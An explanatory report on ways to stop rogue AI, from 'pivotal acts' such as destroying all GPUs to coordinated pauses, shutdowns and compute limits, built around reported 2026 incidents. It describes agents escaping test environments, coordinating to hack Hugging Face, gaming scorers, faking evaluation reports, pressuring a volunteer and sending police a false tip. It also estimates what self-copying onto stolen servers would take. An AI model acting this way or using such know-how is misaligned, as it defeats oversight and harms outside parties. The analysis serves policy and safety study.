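# Stopping rogue AI: drastic unilateral action compared with coordinated pauses, shutdowns and limits on compute

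## Rogue agents, pivotal acts and limits on compute: the terms of the dispute

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and users, in ways they did not intend. Proposals for stopping one, or for preventing anyone from building one, range from drastic acts by a single company or government, such as destroying the world's AI chips, to treaties under which many states would pause or switch off AI together. Most of the cooperative proposals work through compute, which means the chips used to train and run AI and the calculation done on them.

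Much of the recent concern is about agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or other agents. Agents can do harm without a person directing each step. In 2026, for example, a group of them escaped their controls and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) recounts.

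### Rogue AI and loss of control

Researchers usually call the event loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by Somani, Friedman and colleagues at the think tank RAND (2025), defines it as "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) on cutting the electricity to data centers, adopts that wording. It excludes misuse by a human operator and ordinary system failures, because in both cases the authorities can order an owner to act.

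A second RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), uses a broader definition. It defines a rogue AI as the system responsible for any event in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways that neither developers nor users intended, even if there is no prospect of catastrophe. An agent that escapes its test environment for an hour and copies a few harmless files would meet this definition but arguably not the narrower one.

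Because definitions differ this way across the field, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) proposes a scale based on severity and persistence, rising from deviation to bounded loss of control to strict loss of control. The grade affects the choice of remedy. Vermeer considers only the extreme case, a rogue AI that has spread or will probably spread around the world and threatens imminent catastrophe. Colgan and colleagues think people would most want to cut the power in an intermediate case, where a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable hardware. A remedy drastic enough for Vermeer's case would be far out of proportion in theirs.

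### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

The drastic proposals take their vocabulary from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later".

"Pivotal" originally described any event of astronomical significance, including existential catastrophes such as an AI with alien goals taking over everything. By late 2021, according to Arbital, researchers had narrowed it to good events, which decisively secure a win or drastically raise the probability of one, because they kept needing a word for those alone.

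Arbital treats this as a guarded term, meaning that writers should not stretch it to cover work that merely helps. It illustrates the threshold with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any human. Red aces are good outcomes, black aces are fatal, and humanity keeps dealing until an ace turns up. An act that changed the aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red would be pivotal. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be highly desirable but not pivotal, and dealing the cards 1 percent more slowly would not be pivotal either. Arbital rates even a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as a borderline case. By that standard, most pauses and slowdowns are not pivotal acts.

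The candidates on Arbital's list include greatly enhancing human intelligence, running digital copies of human researchers at high speed, and preventing hostile superintelligences from arising. The debate has mostly been about prevention, and there a pivotal act means a single action that decisively improves humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI, in most examples by stopping anyone from building a dangerous one. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky gives his usual example, "burn all GPUs" (the chips that do most AI computation). He offers it as a rough gauge of how much power such an act would take, and says he does not advocate it.

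Andrew Critch agrees that humanity needs a large change of course but objects to pivotal acts because they rely on one actor to make all of it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he proposed instead a pivotal process, in which many acts by many people and institutions bring about the same change. His example is an "AI immune system" that combines a far more secure internet with a network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters, which would physically disable any equipment that appeared to be running rogue agents. Critch would call this system a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it, even though the resulting hardware would be the same.

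### Three targets

Arguments about stopping AI often conflate three targets: an AI that is already loose, a developer who might build a dangerous one, and a rival state's project. Critch combined two of them in an earlier post, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He supported developing the means to destroy hardware in emergencies such as an AGI leaking onto the internet or an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) The same device might work in both emergencies, but the people using it would face very different problems.

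Once an AI is loose, defenders have to find and stop every copy faster than it spreads. Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, observes that there is extensive research on alignment and prevention but very little on how to respond once an AI system is operating outside human control. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

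A developer, by contrast, has offices, staff and a government that can regulate it. Pivotal acts were originally meant to stop developers. Yudkowsky describes their purpose as preventing "other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world". He considers this urgent because he expects five more actors to have the capability to destroy the world two years after the leading actor gains it. Hunting down one escaped AI while the other laboratories carried on would therefore not achieve that purpose.

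No regulator has authority over a rival state, so a government can only bargain with it, pressure it or use force. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might manage a few states that refuse to cooperate. He also says states hesitate to move first because a government that slows its own AI development alone risks falling behind its rivals.

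### Training, inference and weights

Whether a measure can work depends largely on which stage of a model's development or use it interrupts. Training is the computation that produces or improves a model by processing vast amounts of data and adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe training as the most compute-intensive part of development.

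Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Meta reports that training its model Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure that *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) uses for comparison. A chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 3,000 years for that many operations, and 16,000 such chips would need about ten weeks.

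Inference is the computation that runs a finished model, including one acting as an agent. It takes far less hardware than training. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and can then run on a cluster of only a few. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, and many copies can run at once. The weights of the top open models, which anyone may download, take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Colgan and colleagues note that the sites that could run a system are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it. Strong systems also run across many machines, which is why Axios found "no single plug to pull".

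The main coordinated measures differ in which stage they act on:

| Measure | What it does | Stage | Effect on agents already running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Temporarily stops stated development activities, such as training above a given size | Training | None |
| Shutdown | Switches off models or facilities that are already running | Inference | Stops every copy it reaches |
| Throttling | Limits how much compute an activity may use, or how fast it may proceed, without stopping it | Either | Slows them if the limit covers inference |
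| Waiting period | Bars the use of a new model to improve later models for a fixed time | Inference that feeds later training | None, outside AI research |

People have sometimes used "pause" more broadly. In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI among people who all thought the technology was dangerous, but they could not agree on what "pause" meant. *Pause For Thought*, an account of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes their common ground as a government ban on frontier models, for example those trained with more compute than OpenAI's GPT-4. Existing models would keep running, and smaller models and new uses would continue, perhaps under a regulator.

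Barnett concludes that governments should act before training. A state that deletes a dangerous model may be unable to prove to other states that no copy survives, and containing the model would mean monitoring even small clusters capable of running it. The regime he analyzes permits inference on existing systems, on the premise that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. He defines that danger broadly enough to include a model that could substantially help to develop a harmful successor, so the premise could fail well before any model could cause a catastrophe by itself.

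### Compute as a handle, and where it slips

Chips are physical objects, unlike data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy and share. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why governments can control chips. Large-scale AI work is detectable, since it often needs thousands of specialized chips in data centers that use a lot of power. Chips are excludable, since whoever controls a chip can stop others from using it. Computing power is quantifiable, since it is easy to measure and report. And very few firms dominate the key steps of the supply chain, including chip design, fabrication and the extreme ultraviolet lithography used to print the circuits. Barnett adds that most of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centers.

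Sastry and colleagues describe several ways to control AI through compute. Governments could keep an international registry of chips, put physical limits on the networking between them, or require several parties to consent before a risky training run starts. An agreement between rivals also needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. Barnett describes a crude fallback for states that do not trust electronic monitoring, in which they power off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. They would then lose the economic benefit of running existing models. He also thinks that slowing or steering AI development requires largely the same monitoring as halting it, so a modest limit may be nearly as hard to police as a ban.

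Compute controls are weakest against software that already exists, because a cap on training does not stop anyone from running a model whose weights they have already copied.

Small clusters are a second gap, because distributed training lets many separate groups of chips train one model over ordinary network connections. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* simulated such training under the hardware restrictions of an international agreement that researchers proposed in 2025. In the simulation, 101 clusters, each too small to require monitoring, matched the training compute of GPT-4, and 625 matched that of Llama 3.1-405B. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP over connections of 100 megabits per second cost about three times as much as the same training in one place. These results extrapolate from published experiments, so an actual run at that scale might go worse.

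Improvements in algorithms also lower the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low estimate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in about two years, and at the high estimate in about seven months. A fixed threshold could therefore stay useful for years or become outdated before a legislature adopted it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes shortcuts that don't require a new algorithm for training from scratch. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. Another is fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the original run.

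A model can also perform better than its training compute would predict if it uses more compute at inference, by working longer on each problem or by making many attempts and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as a separate loophole in training thresholds. Counting inference compute would not close the loophole permanently, because better algorithms also reduce the amount of inference compute needed. Barnett writes that governments might have to monitor inference as well as training if longer inference could make a model dangerously capable. He adds that if such inference took a great deal of compute, it might be feasible only on large clusters that governments would already be monitoring.

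### Three questions for every proposal

A ban on large training runs would not stop agents that are already running, but destroying chips might, provided the agents depend on those chips and have no copies elsewhere.

An actor working alone needs capability above all, such as weapons, access to someone else's systems or, in Yudkowsky's version, an AI powerful enough to do the job and safe enough to trust with it. An agreement requires consent, verification and time, and more of each as the number of parties it has to bind increases.

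A measure can fail by missing its target, being used in response to a false alarm, or provoking somebody into a worse response, and some of these failures leave room for another attempt. Barnett classes a state's refusal of international verification as reversible, and the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If talks collapse, negotiators can meet again, but if a signatory secretly trained such a model, no later agreement could reliably remove it.

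## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and what a development pause would have stopped

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They were outside OpenAI's control for days, but they ran on the company's own machines, and it could have switched them off at any time.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks OpenAI uses to measure how well a model finds and exploits software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use in a more restricted form. Most of the damage came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and did not plan to release.

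OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigate on its premises for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found one another on an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, so they looked for ways to fool the scoring program and searched Hugging Face mainly for clues to how it worked. In their logged reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their assignment. Even so, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined.

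They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR's figures are estimates. Its investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they could not question the research model. OpenAI could also remove non-public details from the published account, though METR reports that every removal important to the conclusions is noted in the text.

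### Who noticed, and what ended the attack

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the company announced on July 16 that it had detected and contained an autonomous agent in its systems, relying substantially on its own AI-based defenses. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe.

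By then the attack was over. A large share of the agents had stopped at the same time around the start of July 12, including every central coordinator that METR identified. METR could not find out why. Hugging Face cut off the rest on July 13. Nobody at OpenAI had decided to stop the attack, because nobody there knew about it.

On July 19, OpenAI's own monitoring flagged agents that were breaking into the company's internal systems. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs shortly afterwards. On July 20, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI discovered its responsibility through this request, because Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials while dealing with its intruder.

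OpenAI needed nine days to account for every version of the research model, even though it owned the models and controlled the environment they ran in. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that they had used for messages. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked its weights. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and inference on the research model and on models derived from it. On July 29, it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family.

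Stopping agents also does not undo what they have already done. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access using keys and code that the earlier agents left behind.

OpenAI missed several chances to act sooner, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet around May 26. A security tool raised an alert on June 27, and the on-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that they didn't need to stop it. The agents overloaded a server, and on July 5 responders took it offline after finding that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and the next day agents set up the message board they used to organize the attack.

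### When a pause would have had to begin

A ban on large training runs declared in July would not have stopped the attack. Evaluation is inference, and the models already existed.

The same ban might have helped if it had begun in May. OpenAI trained the research model while agents had a message board and internet access, both unintended, so an early halt could have left the model unfinished or at least kept it from practicing with them. GPT-5.6 Sol might still have caused trouble, since one of its agents independently repeated a key step of the break-in, although Sol played a much smaller part overall.

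A wider pause, covering evaluation and any use of tools by the most capable models, would have prevented the attack if it had been in force on July 8. OpenAI could have imposed one on its own after the June 27 alert or the July 5 server failure. A pause in response to the attack would have come too late, because OpenAI did not make the connection until a week after Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

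### Other incidents in 2026

The other incidents that companies and governments disclosed in 2026 were similar, and most happened during evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models broke into three organizations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before the registry's security system removed it.

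Anthropic found these cases in July by searching 141,006 past runs, the earliest of them from April. In August it found a fourth case, from January, that it had missed. In that case an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible, then tried to abandon the task but could not because of a flaw in the set-up. It then broke into an outside system. The session ended only when it had used up its computing budget, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. One testing company, Irregular, built the environments in all four cases.

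In August, Meta disclosed an incident that UKTN's *Rogue AIs are wreaking havoc, what is going on?* calls eerily similar to those at OpenAI and Anthropic. All three companies' cases reportedly involved the same testing vendor (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer, who refused, into accepting malicious code. AISI ended every run within an hour of its first alert on July 28, but the activity had begun on July 25.

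OpenAI has disclosed further cases on a public incident page. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian news report, describes four from June. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet and used it to make a purchase. In another, a model downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data from an organization's internal system. OpenAI discovered three of the four only in August or September. By mid-October, the page listed 19 incidents. In the latest, on October 6, a model that was supposed to check evaluation results tried to upload fraudulent reports about them.

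In May, agents in OpenAI training runs began leaving each other messages and looking for ways onto the internet. On September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in another training run allegedly escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarizes the state lawsuit that makes this allegation. California also claims that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but let the run continue for two more hours.

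One case inside Anthropic involved a released model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The company had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and on July 18 the model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police site marked the tip as spam, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

The table compares two hypothetical pauses, each already in force when the incident began. The narrow one bans training runs above a given size, and the wide one also covers evaluation and tool use. Entries with "presumably" are inferred from who was running the work.

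| Incident | Stage | Whose compute | Would the narrow pause have prevented it? | Would the wide pause? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July | Evaluation | OpenAI's | No, unless it had begun by about May | Yes | METR, OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents exchange messages and seek internet access, May | Training | OpenAI's | Yes, if the runs were above the limit | Yes | OpenAI |
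| OpenAI models spend from a wallet and take data, June | Evaluation | Presumably OpenAI's | No | Yes | Financiarul |
| OpenAI agent contacts a chatbot, September 20 | Training | Presumably OpenAI's | Yes, if the run was above the limit | Yes | IBTimes UK |
| OpenAI's checking model tries to upload false reports, October 6 | Evaluation | Presumably OpenAI's | No | Yes | Financiarul |
| Four sets of break-ins by Claude models, from January | Evaluation | Dedicated test machines, in environments built by Irregular | No | Yes, if it bound contractors | Anthropic, SecurityWeek |
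| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip, July | Internal use | Presumably Anthropic's | No | Yes, if it covered released models | Associated Press |
| Meta's incident, disclosed in August | Evaluation | Reportedly in a vendor's test environment | No | Yes, if it bound contractors | UKTN, Ofonagoro |
| Agents target real people in AISI's tests, July | Evaluation | AISI's research environment | No | Only if it bound government testers | AISI |

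The narrow pause might have prevented two of the nine, depending on how the rule counts compute. A limit that counted only new computation might not cover a fine-tuning run.

The wide pause does much better, but it would also halt the tests that developers and governments use to find out whether a model is dangerous. Exempting sealed test environments would not solve this, because OpenAI and Anthropic both believed that theirs were sealed.

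The list is certainly incomplete. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, and that it had made 27 of those cases public by mid-November. No court has tested the claim, and the figure is not a count of successful attacks. No entry in the table involves a member of the public using a product, and AISI reports no clear sign of similar behavior outside testing. That may be partly because the companies searched mainly their own test and training records.

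### Agents that a pause would miss

Every agent in the table ran in an environment that its developer, a contractor or a government tester could shut down. Other agents run outside such environments, and a pause on development would not stop them.

Released models are the easiest of these to deal with if the developer hosts them, because it can withdraw a model or cut off a customer. Open weights are harder because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

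Running a copy takes surprisingly little hardware. Mistral Large 4, for example, has 1.05 trillion parameters, or weights, which take up 1,050 gigabytes at one byte each. A common type of AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so fourteen chips can hold the weights. An operator would need somewhat more capacity for the model's working memory.

Running the model also takes little computation. It uses only 49 billion of its parameters to produce each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Each active parameter requires roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes 2 × 49 billion, or about 10¹¹, operations (FLOP). A frontier training run takes 10²⁶ FLOP or more, enough for the model to produce about 10¹⁵ (a million billion) tokens.

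If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, finishing the training run in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips. The fourteen chips that hold the finished model would need almost 570 years to complete the same run.

A swarm as large as the one that found the message board would still use little compute by this standard. If 1,200 agents each produced 50 tokens a second for five days, they would generate about 26 billion tokens and use 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about one part in 40,000 of the training run. Real agents also use compute to read long inputs, and chips spend much of their time waiting for data. But even a hundredfold increase would bring the total to less than 0.3 percent of the training run, so a limit designed to catch training runs would not detect such a swarm. OpenAI has not published the size of the models involved, so these figures illustrate the scale and do not reconstruct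 the July attack.

### Copies on stolen machines

The hardest agents to stop would be those that copied themselves onto computers without the owners' knowledge. To do this, an agent would have to obtain its own weights, find suitable chips, install itself and avoid removal. Copying 1,050 gigabytes of weights over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 23 hours, and the destination must have a group of AI chips free, which rules out an ordinary home computer.

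AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models' success rates on its tests of tasks related to self-replication rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. AISI nevertheless judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where defenders are present and a single failed step can end the attempt.

Those results predate the 2026 incidents, which offer indirect evidence. The Hugging Face attackers gained administrator-level control over other people's servers. A GPT-5.6 model spent money it had found. Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed, then found an email provider that did not require one. All these abilities would help a model replicate. But in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI describes agents running commands on stolen servers, which is much easier than moving a whole model there. Anthropic reports that Claude did not copy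 itself out in any of the three incidents the company disclosed in July, and AISI saw no agent try to break out of its test environment. The 2026 evidence therefore weakens AISI's earlier judgment but does not overturn it.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one at OpenAI could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that one controller directs. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He wrote this in September 2026, so the window runs from March to September 2027. He is warning about what such a swarm could be capable of, and he doesn't estimate how likely it is.

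How much a pause could do about such a botnet depends on where the model runs. If the agents stayed on a developer's chips and sent instructions to the hijacked computers, shutting down inference would stop the instructions but leave the malicious software in place. If the weights had also reached stolen AI servers, defenders would have to find each group of chips. In either case, a training pause would help only by preventing a more capable successor. Amodei says the slower pace he wants does not mean halting training.

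### Engineering failures or rogue AI

Some critics think "rogue" is the wrong word. Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the real issues. Others quoted by the Associated Press blame lax security at the companies.

A good deal of evidence supports this view. The agents in these cases were mostly doing what a hacking test requires, often on tasks that could not be completed as designed. Testers had removed the usual safeguards and left connections open, and OpenAI's staff let a run continue after an alert. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. Anthropic at first judged its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

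Anthropic withdrew that judgment in September. It had originally accepted Mythos 5's statement that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers then re-ran the model from points in the original transcript, with clearer evidence that the target was real. The model's behavior barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It warns that the simulated results may not carry over to real conditions.

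In AISI's runs, a faulty prompt had made some tasks look impossible, but agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI decided the July attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

The two explanations are compatible. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner quoted in Financiarul, suggests that automated scorers failed to detect cheating by OpenAI's agents and so rewarded it, making the agents more likely to cheat again. That would be an engineering mistake in training that produced a misaligned model. The July agents also count as rogue AI under the definition used here, which does not require an AI to have goals of its own.

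If the critics are right, a long halt to training would be a poor remedy, because it would leave badly run tests in place. Regulators would do better to require independent checks that test environments are sealed, monitoring that stops a run automatically, confirmation that tasks can be solved, and prompt disclosure. These rules would have to bind contractors and government testers as well as the large companies. Countries could adopt them one at a time. A wide pause would be useful mainly as a short stop while companies made the repairs. Anthropic believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four of its incidents, though it now blames the models too.

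The September 20 escape is a reason to be cautious about relying on such rules alone. If California's account is correct, OpenAI had already strengthened its defenses and its monitoring worked, but nothing stopped the run automatically. Better engineering could fix that, but it is less clear that each repair would hold against the next model, so concern about alignment supports slowing training as well as fixing the tests. The companies' later pauses and the shutdown bills in Congress drew on concerns about both the tests and alignment.

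Isolation also cannot protect the public from agents whose purpose is to use the internet. Their safety depends on how the model behaves and on filters that block dangerous actions. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the company's three main incidents. A developer can keep such filters running on a model it hosts, but someone who runs open weights on fourteen chips of their own can leave the filters out.

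## Destroying the world's AI chips: the argument over pivotal acts

No developer can switch off a copy of a model that somebody else is running on their own chips. The best-known example of a pivotal act would remove this obstacle by destroying all the chips. It comes from a September 2021 conversation on Discord, in which Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked Eliezer Yudkowsky what kinds of AI he had in mind when he called alignment difficult. Yudkowsky described an AGI that builds self-replicating nanosystems (machines on the scale of molecules), releases them into the open air and uses them only to melt every GPU on Earth.

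He offered this as a gauge of the power required, not as a plan, and to convey how far such an act would fall outside what politicians would consider. He said he had a different act in mind, which he did not describe, that was equally unacceptable politically but would be easier to align an AI to perform. Melting GPUs is needlessly hard because the machines would have to work safely in every environment that contains a GPU. In *AGI Ruin*, published by MIRI in June 2022, he called the example "a mild overestimate" of the power required. He also tests alignment proposals by asking whether they could align a system capable of shutting down all the world's GPUs.

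Some people took the idea more literally. Andrew Critch writes in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed the first laboratory with AGI should shut down the others by force. Others joked about melting chip factories, and it was hard to tell whether they were proposing it.

### The argument in four steps

The case for a pivotal act runs as follows:

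1. One sufficiently powerful unaligned AI is enough to cause a catastrophe from which humanity cannot recover.
2. Soon after the first actor can build such an AI, many others will be able to.
3. Persuasion and ordinary policy will not stop all of them.
4. Somebody must therefore use a limited, aligned AI to stop them while few actors have the capability.

Yudkowsky supports step 1 with a scenario in which an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It then persuades someone to mix the proteins into a microscopic factory, which builds weapons that spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at once. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* objects that, in a society like today's, an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself too. Yudkowsky's scenario partly answers this, since his nanomachines run on sunlight and do not need human industry.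 The objection therefore applies mainly to an AI that still depends on people. Such an AI would have a reason to wait, which would give humans more time to notice it but would not make them safe.

Other AIs might also defend humanity. *Success without dignity* considers it plausible that aligning AIs of roughly human ability will be cheap and easy, so that aligned systems greatly outnumber misaligned ones, but it also says alignment could be extremely hard. Even if alignment is easy, superior numbers may not be enough. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that defenders have to secure many weak points, while an attacker needs to succeed only once.

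*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes how an attacker could avoid well-defended networks. The owner of an AGI could tell it to hide, build robotic factories, underground if necessary, and keep improving itself until it had a weapon nobody could counter. The AGI in this scenario is aligned with its owner, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. Step 1 therefore depends on whether a hidden project could outgrow all the visible ones. The 2026 incidents are little help in judging this, because the agents involved were far weaker than the systems in this argument.

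For step 2, Yudkowsky estimated in 2021 that, at best, there would be a period of three months to two years in which only a very few actors had AGI. His later forecast that five more actors would have it within two years fits that range. The number of actors matters because small risks accumulate. If six projects each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent. With twenty projects, it would be about 88 percent.

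These risks would not be fully independent, however. If the first developer found a reliable alignment method and shared it, later projects that used it would add much less danger than the formula suggests. Reaching a given level of capability is getting cheaper, which supports Yudkowsky's view that more actors will follow, but his figures for how many and how soon are guesses.

Critch disputes step 3 most, and his alternative depends on that step being wrong. Yudkowsky's example of an inadequate policy is deploying GPT-4 on Twitter to improve public debate with well-sourced arguments. He thinks this might be worthwhile but would not stop a laboratory six months behind the leader.

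### Whether a limited AI could do the job

Step 4 requires an AI capable enough to stop every other project but limited enough to trust. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone is on course to build one. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* he argues that "there are no pivotal weak acts", meaning that an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop the other projects. He compares a sufficiently strong system to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while people actively maintain the conditions that prevent a meltdown.

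Ngo suggested having the AI work on alignment instead, making progress faster than humans can. He thought solving intellectual problems might be safer than acting in the world, and that an AI could understand the world much better than people do while being less inclined than people to pursue its own goals. For instance, an AI trained to prove theorems might far exceed human mathematicians without having goals outside mathematics.

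Yudkowsky thought Ngo's task was more dangerous than building nanosystems, because it would require an AI to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He also argued that abilities that look separate have a lot in common. For example, he said, a system that has learned to drive red cars can drive blue ones with little modification, whether or not its designers want it to. He conceded that a fairly shallow system might safely prove one very hard theorem. He said he would be extremely interested if proving theorems could save the world, but he knew of no way to do that.

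If Ngo is right, researchers could use relatively safe AI to solve alignment first and might never need to attack anyone's hardware. In Yudkowsky's view, the AI that melts the GPUs would be among the most dangerous systems anyone could build. He says he would accept one with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also notes that its operators could not practice, since people would notice a failed attempt to burn all GPUs.

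Even a perfectly aligned AI might not be strong enough to destroy the world's AI chips. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner of a race to AGI could completely dominate the losers. If the leader were only slightly ahead, rival governments could defend their data centers and strike back.

### What the plan does to a laboratory and its rivals

Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after a safe AGI exists, one will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he doesn't think the first laboratory to build a safe AGI should therefore attack the others. The methods he has in mind include hacking competitors and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, running automated media campaigns to get them shut down, and threatening to do any of these.

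His main concern in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* is the harm such a plan does during the years before anyone can carry it out. A laboratory would have to recruit people willing to take a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and other institutions would become reluctant to work with it. As the laboratory grew, staff would start to suspect newcomers of disloyalty to the plan. Once it had a powerful system, the laboratory would be under pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves, even if the system was not ready.

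Rivals would find out, if only because employees change jobs. They would then have reason to fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety, and to take greater risks to build AGI first. In a follow-up post, Critch adds that the laboratory's own chief executive should worry too, because an employee willing to attack other companies for the greater good might slip out with a thumb drive and use an AGI against their employer.

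A company that expects a physical attack has a reason to hurry besides commercial competition, and so does its government. This counts against the reply that companies already have so many incentives to race that one more hardly matters, though that may be true of commercial incentives.

Another reply, from a commenter, is that good people who happen to end up with an AI capable of a pivotal act should carry one out, even if nobody should found a company for that purpose. The commenter thought the team could weigh the risk that its AI was misaligned against the risk of waiting, and asked whether there was any reason to expect such teams to be biased. Critch's account of laboratory culture suggests that they would be, because a team that has spent years preparing to save the world will find it hard to conclude that its AI is unsafe and that it should let a competitor go first.

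### Whether institutions would act in time

Critch's alternative starts before AGI exists. A company that develops surprising capabilities can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and those people can then help bring about regulation. If anyone plans emergency equipment for destroying hardware, he wants it to be someone other than the AI laboratories.

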